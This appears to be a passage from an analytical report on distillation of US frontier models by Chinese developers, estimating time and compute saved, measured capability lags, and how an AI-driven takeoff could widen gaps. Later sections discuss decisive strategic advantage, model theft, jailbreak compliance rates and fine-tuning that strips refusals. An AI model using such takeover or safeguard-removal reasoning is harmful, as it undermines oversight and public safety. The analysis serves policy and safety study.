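Real projects give a rough idea of how long those stages last. OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 nearly 19 weeks later, on 20 January 2025, though DeepSeek may have begun before o1 appeared. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that used limited public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, in about seven months. Epoch also notes that a follower who learned the whole recipe on release day would still have to train a model, which might take three months. MiniMax and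 Z.ai use much more computing on experiments than on final training runs, so finding a recipe still takes them a lot of computing, whatever they copy.

The stages can also overlap, which further reduces the time saved. Suppose the agent's developer starts looking for a recipe after one week, using the first human-written examples. The recipe takes seven weeks, so it is ready at the end of week eight, just as the last human-written data arrives. With a teacher, all the data arrives after one week, but the recipe still isn't ready until the end of week eight, so the developer saves money but no time.

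A teacher can also shorten stages other than the data stage. It can grade experiments, which speeds up the search for a recipe, and a student that starts from good examples may need less reinforcement learning. If the recipe took five weeks instead of seven and the reinforcement learning six instead of ten, the follower with separate stages would save 13 weeks of 30, or 43%. Much of the disagreement below is about whether a teacher shortens those later stages.

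### The case for a large saving

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim. They call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' work and say it makes development timelines "significantly shorter". The advisory's summary doesn't include an estimate in weeks. The best support for the claim is the range of what the agencies say the companies took, which includes help with reinforcement learning as well as examples for fine-tuning. If the accusation is right, distillation shortened several stages of development.

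The companies' effort to collect outputs shows that they valued them, but it is weak evidence that the outputs were central to their progress. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, adds up Anthropic's disclosures to about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. But the outputs were cheap. At the $1.60 per thirty-step transcript worked out earlier, Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges would have cost about $1.5 million, if each exchange was one step. A company that spends far more than that on chips would buy the data even if it saved only a week or two.

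Followers gain most from a teacher model in areas where they have not yet built anything of their own. Lambert, who doubts the larger claims, agrees with the agencies on this point. He wrote in Interconnects in February that a lab without a full training process for a capability can get a massive boost by quickly distilling data from the leading model. His example in August was CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs were far ahead. In the stage model, building a first working version of a skill looks like the ten-week project, while matching the frontier looks more like the thirty-week one.

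### Savings in compute

An April essay from Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together.

One piece of evidence comes from DeepSeek's distilled students, whose scores appear in the table in the section on reasoning traces. The essay estimates that an ordinary base model would have needed several times more computing to match them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least several hundred times more on MATH. The result therefore seems specific to the benchmark. Olmo 3 also beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its recipe included improvements other than distillation, so distillation's contribution was at most sixfold.

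The third piece of evidence is OpenAI's small models, which Epoch AI treats as students of the large ones. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. But votes like these also made Vicuna look better than it was. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 has 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.6. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 4.4-point gap equals a little under four months of progress. GPT-5 mini fell that far behind even though its developer owned the teacher and could use everything it computed, so an outsider with only the teacher's text would probably fall further behind.

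Capability tends to rise by similar amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, so the natural way to measure how much of a compute gap a saving covers is logarithmic. A threefold saving covers $\log 3/\log 10$, or 48%, of a tenfold gap, and a fivefold saving covers 70%. The time saved depends on how the follower uses the saving. If a follower's chips would need six months to train a model without a teacher, a threefold saving lets the company either finish in two months, which shortens its catch-up lag by four months, or train for the full six and release a higher-scoring model on the original date.

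The frontier companies distil too, which limits how far a follower closes the gap. Lambert writes that they keep internal models for producing training data, and that an earlier Claude Sonnet became Anthropic's flagship ahead of the larger Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Epoch's argument therefore depends on whether a method helps companies with little compute more than those with a lot. Its author thinks distillation does, because the strongest teachers belong to the companies that need them least, but notes that those companies could also keep their best models private.

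### The case that reinforcement learning does most of the work

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, think claims of dependence are exaggerated. In their view, copied data gives a model its first examples of a skill, which the model then improves through long reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Lambert argued in August that distillation has been losing importance for this reason. When developers did little reinforcement learning, fine-tuning supplied most of an assistant's gain over its base model, so using a better teacher for that stage directly raised the final scores. Fine-tuning now supplies a smaller part of that gain.

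In a June 2026 essay, Millidge expects that losing access to American models would do Chinese developers little harm. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs some early successes to build on, but a developer can get them without a teacher by sampling many attempts from its own model, keeping the correct ones, fine-tuning on those and repeating. Millidge thinks the harder problems are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, checking answers reliably and keeping the attempts up to date as the model changes during training, and that a teacher's transcripts solve none of these.

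The sampling method works better the more often the model already succeeds. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 correct attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If the model succeeds once in 100 tries, it must generate a million attempts, or 10 billion tokens, which is half the number in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, it must generate a trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used to train LLaMA. Copied examples would save a modest amount of computing in the first case and far more in the second. Millidge says that getting a first success is rarely the bottleneck, which is plausible for a company whose base model is already strong but less so for a follower entering a new and difficult field.

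Millidge's main precedent for training without a teacher is R1, because DeepSeek first taught its base model to reason without copied traces. Millidge adds that Microsoft has since deliberately done the same, but doubts that the company removed every such trace from its training text. R1 shows that a teacher isn't necessary, but it is weaker evidence that a follower can catch up as quickly without one, since the same approach left DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model more than 25 points behind the distilled version on AIME. A follower with a 671-billion-parameter base model can do without a teacher more easily than one with a small model, so the time a teacher saves differs between Moonshot and a university.

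People could also replace the teacher for the early examples. Millidge describes American developers as distilling from humans, since they pay data companies billions of dollars for experts' worked solutions, and Chinese developers as distilling from the resulting models. Millidge thinks China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, and that a data industry could grow there quickly if developers needed one. Zyphra, Millidge's company, prefers copying from models because it is far cheaper and nearly as good. Millidge therefore knows the practice first-hand, but the company also has an interest in how the public sees it. If replacing the teacher mostly costs money, losing it would add weeks back to the data stage, as in the thirty-week case, and leave the other stages unchanged.

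Lambert is more cautious than Millidge about how much time distillation saves. In February, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was right to be concerned, but would not call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' later training. Lambert also doubted that its effect on the lag between the US and China would be easy to measure.

### Distillation on the student's own attempts

Both arguments assume that distillation and reinforcement learning are separate stages, and a newer method combines them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt at a problem. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write the same token. Training lowers

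$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,q\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student, $q$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the text before position $t$. Ordinary training on a teacher's text lowers the same kind of divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, averaged over answers that the teacher wrote. Here the average runs over the student's answers, mistakes included.

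In the earlier problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 99 that are divisible by 3 or 5, the student adds 33 and 19 and stops at 52, without subtracting the 6 numbers it counted twice. Reinforcement learning gives the whole attempt one low reward, which applies equally to the good steps and the bad one. On-policy distillation concentrates the training signal on the mistake. Most tokens add almost nothing to the loss. For example, if the student gave a token a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gave it 0.85, the loss term is 0.06. At the point where the student stopped, it gave stopping a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gave it 0.05, so the loss term is 2.48.

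This removes one of Millidge's objections to copying, that another model's text is a poor guide to the situations that the student's own outputs lead to, because the student now learns in those situations. It also brings the teacher into the longest stage of the thirty-week project. Lambert expects later training to depend more on a version with several teachers, which makes it harder to estimate how much the first copied examples contribute to the final model.

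But the method needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, and companies selling access to closed models normally withhold these probabilities. A follower could try to approximate them by asking a closed model for the next token at every point in the attempt. A 10,000-token attempt would take 10,000 requests averaging 5,000 input tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total. At the $3 per million assumed earlier, scoring one attempt would cost $150, and the follower would get a single sampled token at each point instead of a probability. With an open-weight model, the follower could score the attempt by running the model over its 10,000 tokens once, which would cost three cents at the same price.

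So on-policy distillation weakens the claim that teachers matter only at the start, but mostly for open-weight teachers. It is least suited to the closed American models at the centre of the dispute. A second-tier company can use it to approach the best open model quickly. Moonshot's own model is already among the best open models, so it has no stronger open teacher and would use the method mainly to combine its own specialised models.

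### How far behind the followers are

If copying saves a lot of time, followers' lags should be short. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimated lags of six to twelve months. Measured lags have often been shorter, and they depend heavily on how they are measured.

Epoch AI's index gives the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models. For each day since 2023, Epoch's comparison takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the best American model was at the same level, to within one point. The lag averaged seven months up to the end of 2025. It ranged from four months to 14, with the longest lag in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. R1's release fits the shorter end, since R1 scored slightly above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

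A second comparison, by Epoch AI, sets the best open-weight model against the best closed one, regardless of country. The lag was three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to the end of May 2026. These figures are lower than seven months mainly because Epoch uses a looser rule for catching up. It repeatedly resamples its benchmark results to estimate the uncertainty in each score, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring a higher score outright raises the 2026 figure to six months. The open group also includes American models such as Llama.

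Open models trailed the frontier by 8 points on average in early 2026. That gap equals nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, but would have equaled sixteen months at the 6 points a year seen before o1. The same gap in points is therefore a shorter lag in time when the frontier moves faster, even if the follower does nothing differently.

The technical report for DeepSeek's V4, released in April, puts the model "approximately three to six months" behind the frontier (quoted in Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). This is between the estimate of about eight months from CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, and the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, on which V4 looked only two months behind.

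CAISI's tests show where the difference comes from. V4 scored 97% to OpenAI's GPT-5.5's 100% on a competition-maths test, and 90% to 96% on GPQA. The gap was much larger on tests that developers are less likely to have trained for. V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating programs between languages, and 32% to 71% on hacking challenges. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were more than twelve times V4's, so on a task that GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving, V4 had about a 7% chance.

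Estimates for later models are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. Kimi K3 seems to have been closer. SCSP gives index scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5, the leading model when K3 came out in July. At the recent pace of progress, that gap is about four months. By another measure, K3 was just under three months behind, because American models had reached 158 by late April. Epoch re-estimates its scores as results arrive, however, so figures published at different times are only roughly comparable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

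The latest figure is for K3's successor. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot introduced the model on 23 October, and it took 93 days to reach a level set by a closed American model, which EconoTimes doesn't name. On a separate index, K3.1 Pro remained 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
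|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4, DeepSeek's own estimate | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4, CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
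| GLM-5.2, CAISI | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3, from SCSP's index scores | July 2026 | About 3 to 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, EconoTimes | October 2026 | About 3 months |

These lags probably understate the real gap, for two reasons Epoch gives. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Percentages also make the gap look smaller than it is. On Epoch's scale, Fable 5 led K3 by only 3%, which represents about four months of progress. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March.

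### What a narrow gap can't settle

The time saved by copying is the lag a follower would have had without a teacher minus the lag it actually has. Outsiders can see only the actual lag. In the illustrative agent project, they would see a lag of 23 weeks but could not tell whether the follower would otherwise have needed 24 weeks or 40.

Other explanations fit the same data. Epoch suspects that the gap in capability has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has, an explanation that doesn't require distillation. Others can also learn from the innovations DeepSeek has published. Chip problems unrelated to distillation can lengthen a lag too. According to Uren, DeepSeek delayed V4 significantly because it first tried to train the model on Huawei's processors, failed, and went back to Nvidia's.

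The timing is also weak evidence that copying narrowed the gap. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's chart put China 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 behind in November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before or just as they began, and the gap grew again while they continued. Copying may still have helped, since the gap might have grown faster without it. SCSP favours stronger action against distillation, but says that convergence doesn't establish its cause.

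Catching up can also be slow for well-funded American companies. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level on one index 177 days after the Anthropic model appeared, nearly twice the 93 days Moonshot took to reach a different target. Because the targets differ and Amazon may have had other priorities, the gap doesn't measure the time lost by not training on a stronger model's outputs.

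### A test that could

A change in access would tell more than any snapshot. Suppose one follower loses its teacher while a similar one keeps it. Comparing how their lags change removes whatever affects both:

$$\text{effect}=\big(L^{\text{cut}}_{\text{after}}-L^{\text{cut}}_{\text{before}}\big)-\big(L^{\text{kept}}_{\text{after}}-L^{\text{kept}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

If the first follower's lag goes from six months to nine and the second's from six to eight, losing the teacher added one month to the first follower's lag. Something that affected both followers, such as faster progress at the frontier, added the other two. The rule for measuring the lag would have to stay the same throughout, because changing Epoch's rule alone moved the 2026 figure by two months. Each follower releases only a few models a year, so a single comparison would be too noisy to detect an effect as small as one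 month.

A clean test of how much the teacher model matters is hard to find. A company that loses its accounts can return through resellers, switch to another teacher or use an open-weight model, and it keeps the data it has already collected. All of these would make the teacher look less important than it was. The test would have to run long enough for the old data to become outdated.

Anthropic prevents Fable 5 from helping with cybersecurity, so if copying its outputs matters, followers should lag further in hacking than in skills that Fable 5 still demonstrates. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. Developers preferred its website code to Fable 5's, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models in cyberattacks. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5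 for those models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while those models did so in 20 on average.

GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. CAISI found that its hacking skill matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, but that its overall ability matched that of a model six months older. K3's result also has other possible explanations. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and people voting on website design reward appearance, which student models have copied more easily than other qualities since 2023.

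An open developer could run a cleaner experiment on a smaller scale. It would fine-tune one copy of a base model on a teacher's transcripts and another on examples that people wrote or that the model found by sampling, then give both the same reinforcement learning until they reached the same score on private tests. The difference in weeks and GPU-hours between the two copies would be the saving. Repeating the experiment with larger base models would show whether the saving shrinks as Millidge expects. DeepSeek came closest to this with its two 32-billion-parameter models, but it did not give the distilled one any reinforcement learning.

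The effect of actually cutting developers off from stronger models may become harder to measure. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced computing could push Z.ai's next model into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or more. If American companies also close off their models to Chinese developers in the same months, either restriction could explain a wider gap between American and Chinese models in 2027.

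## What copied outputs would do to the spread of capabilities in a takeoff

The lags in the last section come from years in which people did most of the research. If AI systems take over much of it, the leading models could improve several times faster, and a follower that stays six months behind would trail by a much larger gap in capability than it does today. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that each generation of models helps to produce the next one sooner. Its extreme form is an intelligence explosion, a term that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

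### How speed turns a lag into a gap

If the leader improves at a steady rate $v$ and a follower reaches each level $L$ months later, the capability gap between them is

$$G=vL$$

If capability is measured in months of progress at today's pace, $v$ is 1 today and a six-month lag is a gap of 6 months of progress. If the leader speeds up tenfold and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 60 months of progress. A developer that far behind today would be offering a model from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

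Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and AI progress runs at ten times today's pace. The gap then equals 60 months of progress at today's pace. If copying the leader's outputs cuts the lag to four months, the gap falls to 40. If the leader instead withholds its model for six more months, and the follower can't start without it, the lag grows to twelve months and the gap to 120.

These figures assume that the leader's pace has held steady for the whole of the lag. In general, the gap is the progress the leader has made over the last $L$ months:

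$$G(t)=\int_{t-L}^{t}v(s)\,ds$$

If the leader has only recently reached the higher speed, the gap is smaller. In the last column of the table, the leader starts at today's pace and doubles it every three months, reaching ten times today's pace after ten months. The gaps are measured in months of progress at today's pace.

| Follower's position | Lag (months) | Gap at today's pace | Gap at a steady tenfold pace | Gap on first reaching a tenfold pace |
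|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 6 | 6 | 60 | 32 |
| Copying saves two months | 4 | 4 | 40 | 26 |
| Teacher withheld for six more months | 12 | 12 | 120 | 41 |

While the leader is still accelerating, copying its outputs closes the gap by only 6 months of progress, compared with 20 if the fast pace lasts. The effect is smaller because shortening the lag removes its oldest part, when the leader was still slow. Withholding the teacher model also sets the follower back less during the acceleration, adding 9 months of progress to the gap instead of 60.

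The formula also treats the lag as independent of the pace, but a follower with AI researchers of its own would catch up faster. Say that three of the six months go on a training run that AI can't shorten, and the other three on research that AI speeds up by a factor $s$:

$$L=3+\frac{3}{s}$$

If the follower's research also runs ten times faster, its lag is 3.3 months and the gap is 33. If it has fewer chips and its research runs only three times faster, the lag is 4 months and the gap is 40. So access to AI researchers could matter as much to a follower as access to training data, and a stronger model can supply both.

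The idea behind the formula is older than the dispute over distillation. A faction has decisive strategic advantage if it could take over the world if it chose to. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a forum essay, argues that a 30-year technological lead was probably too short to give a faction this advantage through much of history, but probably long enough after the industrial revolution. It conjectures that the lead needed, in calendar time, shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, and estimates that a faction would need a lead of between about four months and three years in a gradual takeoff.

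This is a guess from a few historical cases. Also, a gap in model capability becomes a gap in power only as fast as the leader can use its models to build things. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The leading companies now use their own models for a large share of their research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who copied short snippets out of a chatbot in 2023 and had agents writing entire files by 2025. Chan and colleagues collect Anthropic's later figures, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable ones for its research staff. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding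 Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises its results.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Days of agent work per day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, August 2026 |
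| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

Most of these figures measure activity, which has grown much faster than progress. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, but the company put the speed-up of its whole research effort "well short of" twofold, according to a July note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic still didn't think its research was moving twice as fast. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work as if they were 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026, according to an outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*.

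Faster coding doesn't shorten the experiments, and people still choose what to work on. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. When the agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

Researchers disagree about how much faster the labour has to get before overall progress doubles. The METR note gives a guess of 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of five times and quotes Anthropic's view that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company observes. On any of these views, the leader is still progressing less than twice as fast as it would without AI, so a six-month lag equals between 6 and 12 months of progress at the pace without AI.

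Whether the pace could go on rising without more people or chips is a separate matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that it would if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If it became four times as useful to researchers over that period, each point was worth

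$$4^{1/16}-1\approx 9\%$$

and fourfold is very likely too high. The threshold was therefore out of reach over this period as a whole, though Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, finds that its central estimates do meet the conditions for a self-sustaining loop. Its measure of the returns to efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, so the result could easily go the other way.

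Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI had automated all AI research. If software then became twice as efficient, the same chips would run twice as many AI researchers, who could improve the software further. Progress would speed up if $r$, the returns to research effort, were above 1, and fade if it were below. Earlier estimates of $r$ from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

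Forethought, a research group that has written much of the theory, is more cautious about a tenfold pace. *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the software loop from loops that run through the design and manufacture of chips. In a companion study of the software loop, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If progress ran at three times today's pace, a six-month lag would equal 18 months of progress at today's pace, and a four-month lag would equal 12.

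Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely, though it accepts that AI is changing research jobs abruptly. If there is no fast takeoff, the gap between leaders and followers grows slowly, and copying a stronger model's outputs matters about as much as it does now.

### Why followers might stay close

RAND sets out two views of what would happen to a lead in very capable AI. Rivals might invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as they have with earlier technologies, or the leader might make its lead permanent.

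Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, suggests that followers could erode a leader's advantage by training on its models. If OpenAI uses GPT 6 to train GPT 7, and GPT 7 to train GPT 8, a fast follower could then use GPT 8 to train GPT 9 without having paid to develop GPT 7 or GPT 8, and might even take the lead.

A follower can train on GPT 8's outputs, or it can use the model as a researcher to write code, run experiments and find faults. Using it as a researcher speeds up the stages that copied data barely speeds up, including the search for a training recipe. The terms of use forbid both, but GPT 8's developer can't easily tell a rival's training code from a customer's.

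The public models are already useful for this work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the research skills of models anyone can buy are rising fast enough to make testing harder. A large company could also afford to use them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. A follower with 200 researchers who each spent that much on 250 working days would pay $120 million a year. The true bill might be higher, since the heaviest users spend far more. In August, a tenth of OpenAI's research staff used more than $7,000 a day.

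A student model can also gain research skill. The accused Chinese companies mostly wanted Claude's coding and tool use, and an agent that builds software well can do much of the work of training a model. Cunningham and colleagues think an early acceleration would probably be strongest in fields such as software and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Those are also the fields where students gained most from reasoning traces and where a follower can most easily run its own reinforcement learning. Followers would then be strongest in the same fields where the leader was advancing fastest.

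Open-weight releases spread whatever capabilities one follower has copied. If Moonshot is three months behind the frontier and publishes its model, everyone who can run the model is also three months behind, without having trained anything. The leader can't cut them off by closing their accounts. Running such a model still takes serious equipment. Just storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips.

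Kevin Xu of Interconnected doubts that holding back the newest models would change much. Xu expects it to temporarily set back some independent Chinese labs and barely affect the labs inside large companies. Xu even suggests letting some copying continue, on the grounds that a student can never become more capable than its teacher, so a developer that relies on copying will stay behind. A student can still beat its teacher at an individual skill, as the model that Guha and colleagues trained on R1's labels for court opinions did at that task. Xu's general point resembles Epoch AI's view that copying helps a developer catch up but overtaking requires new methods.

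### Why the leader might pull away

Whitfill's follower needs access to GPT 8, and the leader decides when to grant it. Someone who replied to Whitfill expects companies to keep their best agents for internal use and to release weaker models, narrow ones, or only products the AI has made. Chan and colleagues also say that companies use the relevant systems internally first, so an acceleration could be well under way before outsiders saw any sign. The total lag is then the time the leader holds the model back plus the time the follower takes after release. Lags between released models show only the time after release. If a leader at ten times today's pace held each model back for three months, that would add 30 months of progress at today's pace to the gap, and nobody outside could measure it.

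A company could also sell the model but limit its help with research. Anthropic announced such limits for Claude Fable 5, according to a passage that Willison quotes. The company planned to weaken the model's answers to some requests about AI development without telling users, by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison thought these were the first silent interventions Anthropic had announced, and disliked a model secretly giving worse answers about chip design.

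This partly answers Whitfill's question about how a company could stop its model from helping competitors, but the company still has to recognise them, as it does with altered outputs.

Cunningham and colleagues note that delaying model releases slows the growth of revenue, which pays for the chips. Rivalry among the leaders also makes it hard to wait. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a leading American company called OpenBrain has competitors three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later judged that the top American companies were only zero to two months apart. If so, a company that kept its best model private for six months would lose customers to a rival within two months. A reader of the group's assessment objected that no company is clearly in the lead, because each is ahead in different areas.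 In that case, a follower could train on the outputs of whichever model is best at each skill.

Withholding a model also fails if someone steals it. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company catches up by stealing the parameters of a model that OpenBrain has not released. Theft gives a follower all of the model's capabilities at once, including an AI workforce, while copied text gives it only what the leader's customers can see.

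The strongest reason to expect a widening gap is computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. A follower with a tenth of the chips would have a tenth of the workforce. Its research would run slower, though not ten times slower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Copying does least to offset this compute advantage. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard and thinks the gap between developers with much and little compute could widen even if the difference in their chips stayed the same, because those with more compute can run more of the best AI on their own research.

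*Efficiency vs Capability* helps explain why copying a leader's skills may not be enough for a follower to catch up. More capable AI can take over more kinds of research task, but if the stock of chips stays fixed, each task gets fewer AI researchers. A follower that copies the leader's skills but lacks its chips has this problem. It can get more AI researchers per chip by running a small distilled student instead of a large model, though small students have a narrower range of skills.

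Leaked or published algorithms may also help a follower less than the leader. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new algorithms have worked best at large scale. Their extreme case of this is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $T$ the computing used in training and $C$ the resulting capability. If the leader has $A=10$ and $T=10$, its $C$ is 100. A follower that copies the algorithms but has $T=1$ gets a $C$ of only 1. Under the more usual assumption that $C=A\times T$, the follower would get 10. Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading of the evidence, that developers found large-scale algorithms because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. DeepSeek, which had fewer chips, found methods that save computing.

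Compute might limit the leader too. Chan and colleagues cite limited data suggesting that software alone can't sustain an explosion if experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow. In that case $v$ stays low and the gap stays small.

Even with copied text, the follower also has to train a base model and run reinforcement learning. If progress speeds up tenfold, a three-month training run alone leaves a gap equal to 30 months of progress at the earlier pace. Developers might avoid new runs by repeatedly training an existing model further, but the leader could do the same, and nobody knows how much this can improve a model.

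### Whether safeguards spread with the skills

In its February accusation, Anthropic argued that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. If the developer publishes the model, the risk grows, because no government can control who uses it.

Some safeguards are trained into a model, such as refusing harmful requests. Others are separate from it, such as filters that screen requests and checks on who holds an account. A student doesn't acquire the separate safeguards, because they aren't in the teacher's text. It learns to refuse if it trains on the teacher's refusals, but a follower that wants coding data has no reason to ask for bomb recipes, so the data it collects contains few refusals.

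The clearest evidence of lost refusals in a distilled model is OpenThinker3-7B, which became far more willing to answer harmful requests after training on reasoning traces. Copying may not be the cause. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant on harmless public datasets. Training on Alpaca's machine-written examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from under 1% to about 16%, while training on Dolly's examples, which Databricks employees wrote, raised it to about 19%. So a student can lose refusals through almost any further training that doesn't include them, and the machine-written data did no more damage than the human data.

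CAISI tested a DeepSeek model in September 2025 with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round refusals. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. This fits Anthropic's warning, but it can't show that DeepSeek lost safeguards through distillation, because the company may have done less safety training.

Anthropic's claim therefore holds up as a prediction about followers that add no safety training, whatever data they use. It is weaker as an argument against distillation specifically, because a well-intentioned follower can train refusals back in, even with examples written by the teacher model. Developers can also use copied text to add restrictions of their own. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to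 train DeepSeek's models to steer away from those subjects.

The teacher's safeguards limit which dangerous skills a student can copy, because a teacher that refuses to write exploits supplies no examples of them. But a general gain in coding ability may still make the student better at hacking.

A takeoff would give a follower more reason to skip safety work. At today's pace, a follower that spends six weeks on safety training and testing loses a month and a half of progress relative to the leader. At ten times that pace, it would lose 15 months' worth of today's progress. The leader would face the same temptation if its rivals were close behind.

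### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody wanted to copy. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the models and datasets behind 15 model families and recorded 2,778 dependencies between them, some nine steps away from the finished model. They found 681 separate items behind Olmo 3 alone. In one of their cases, Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on text that Claude 3 had made up, and the new model repeated the same inventions. In principle, a developer could have found that text by reading the data.

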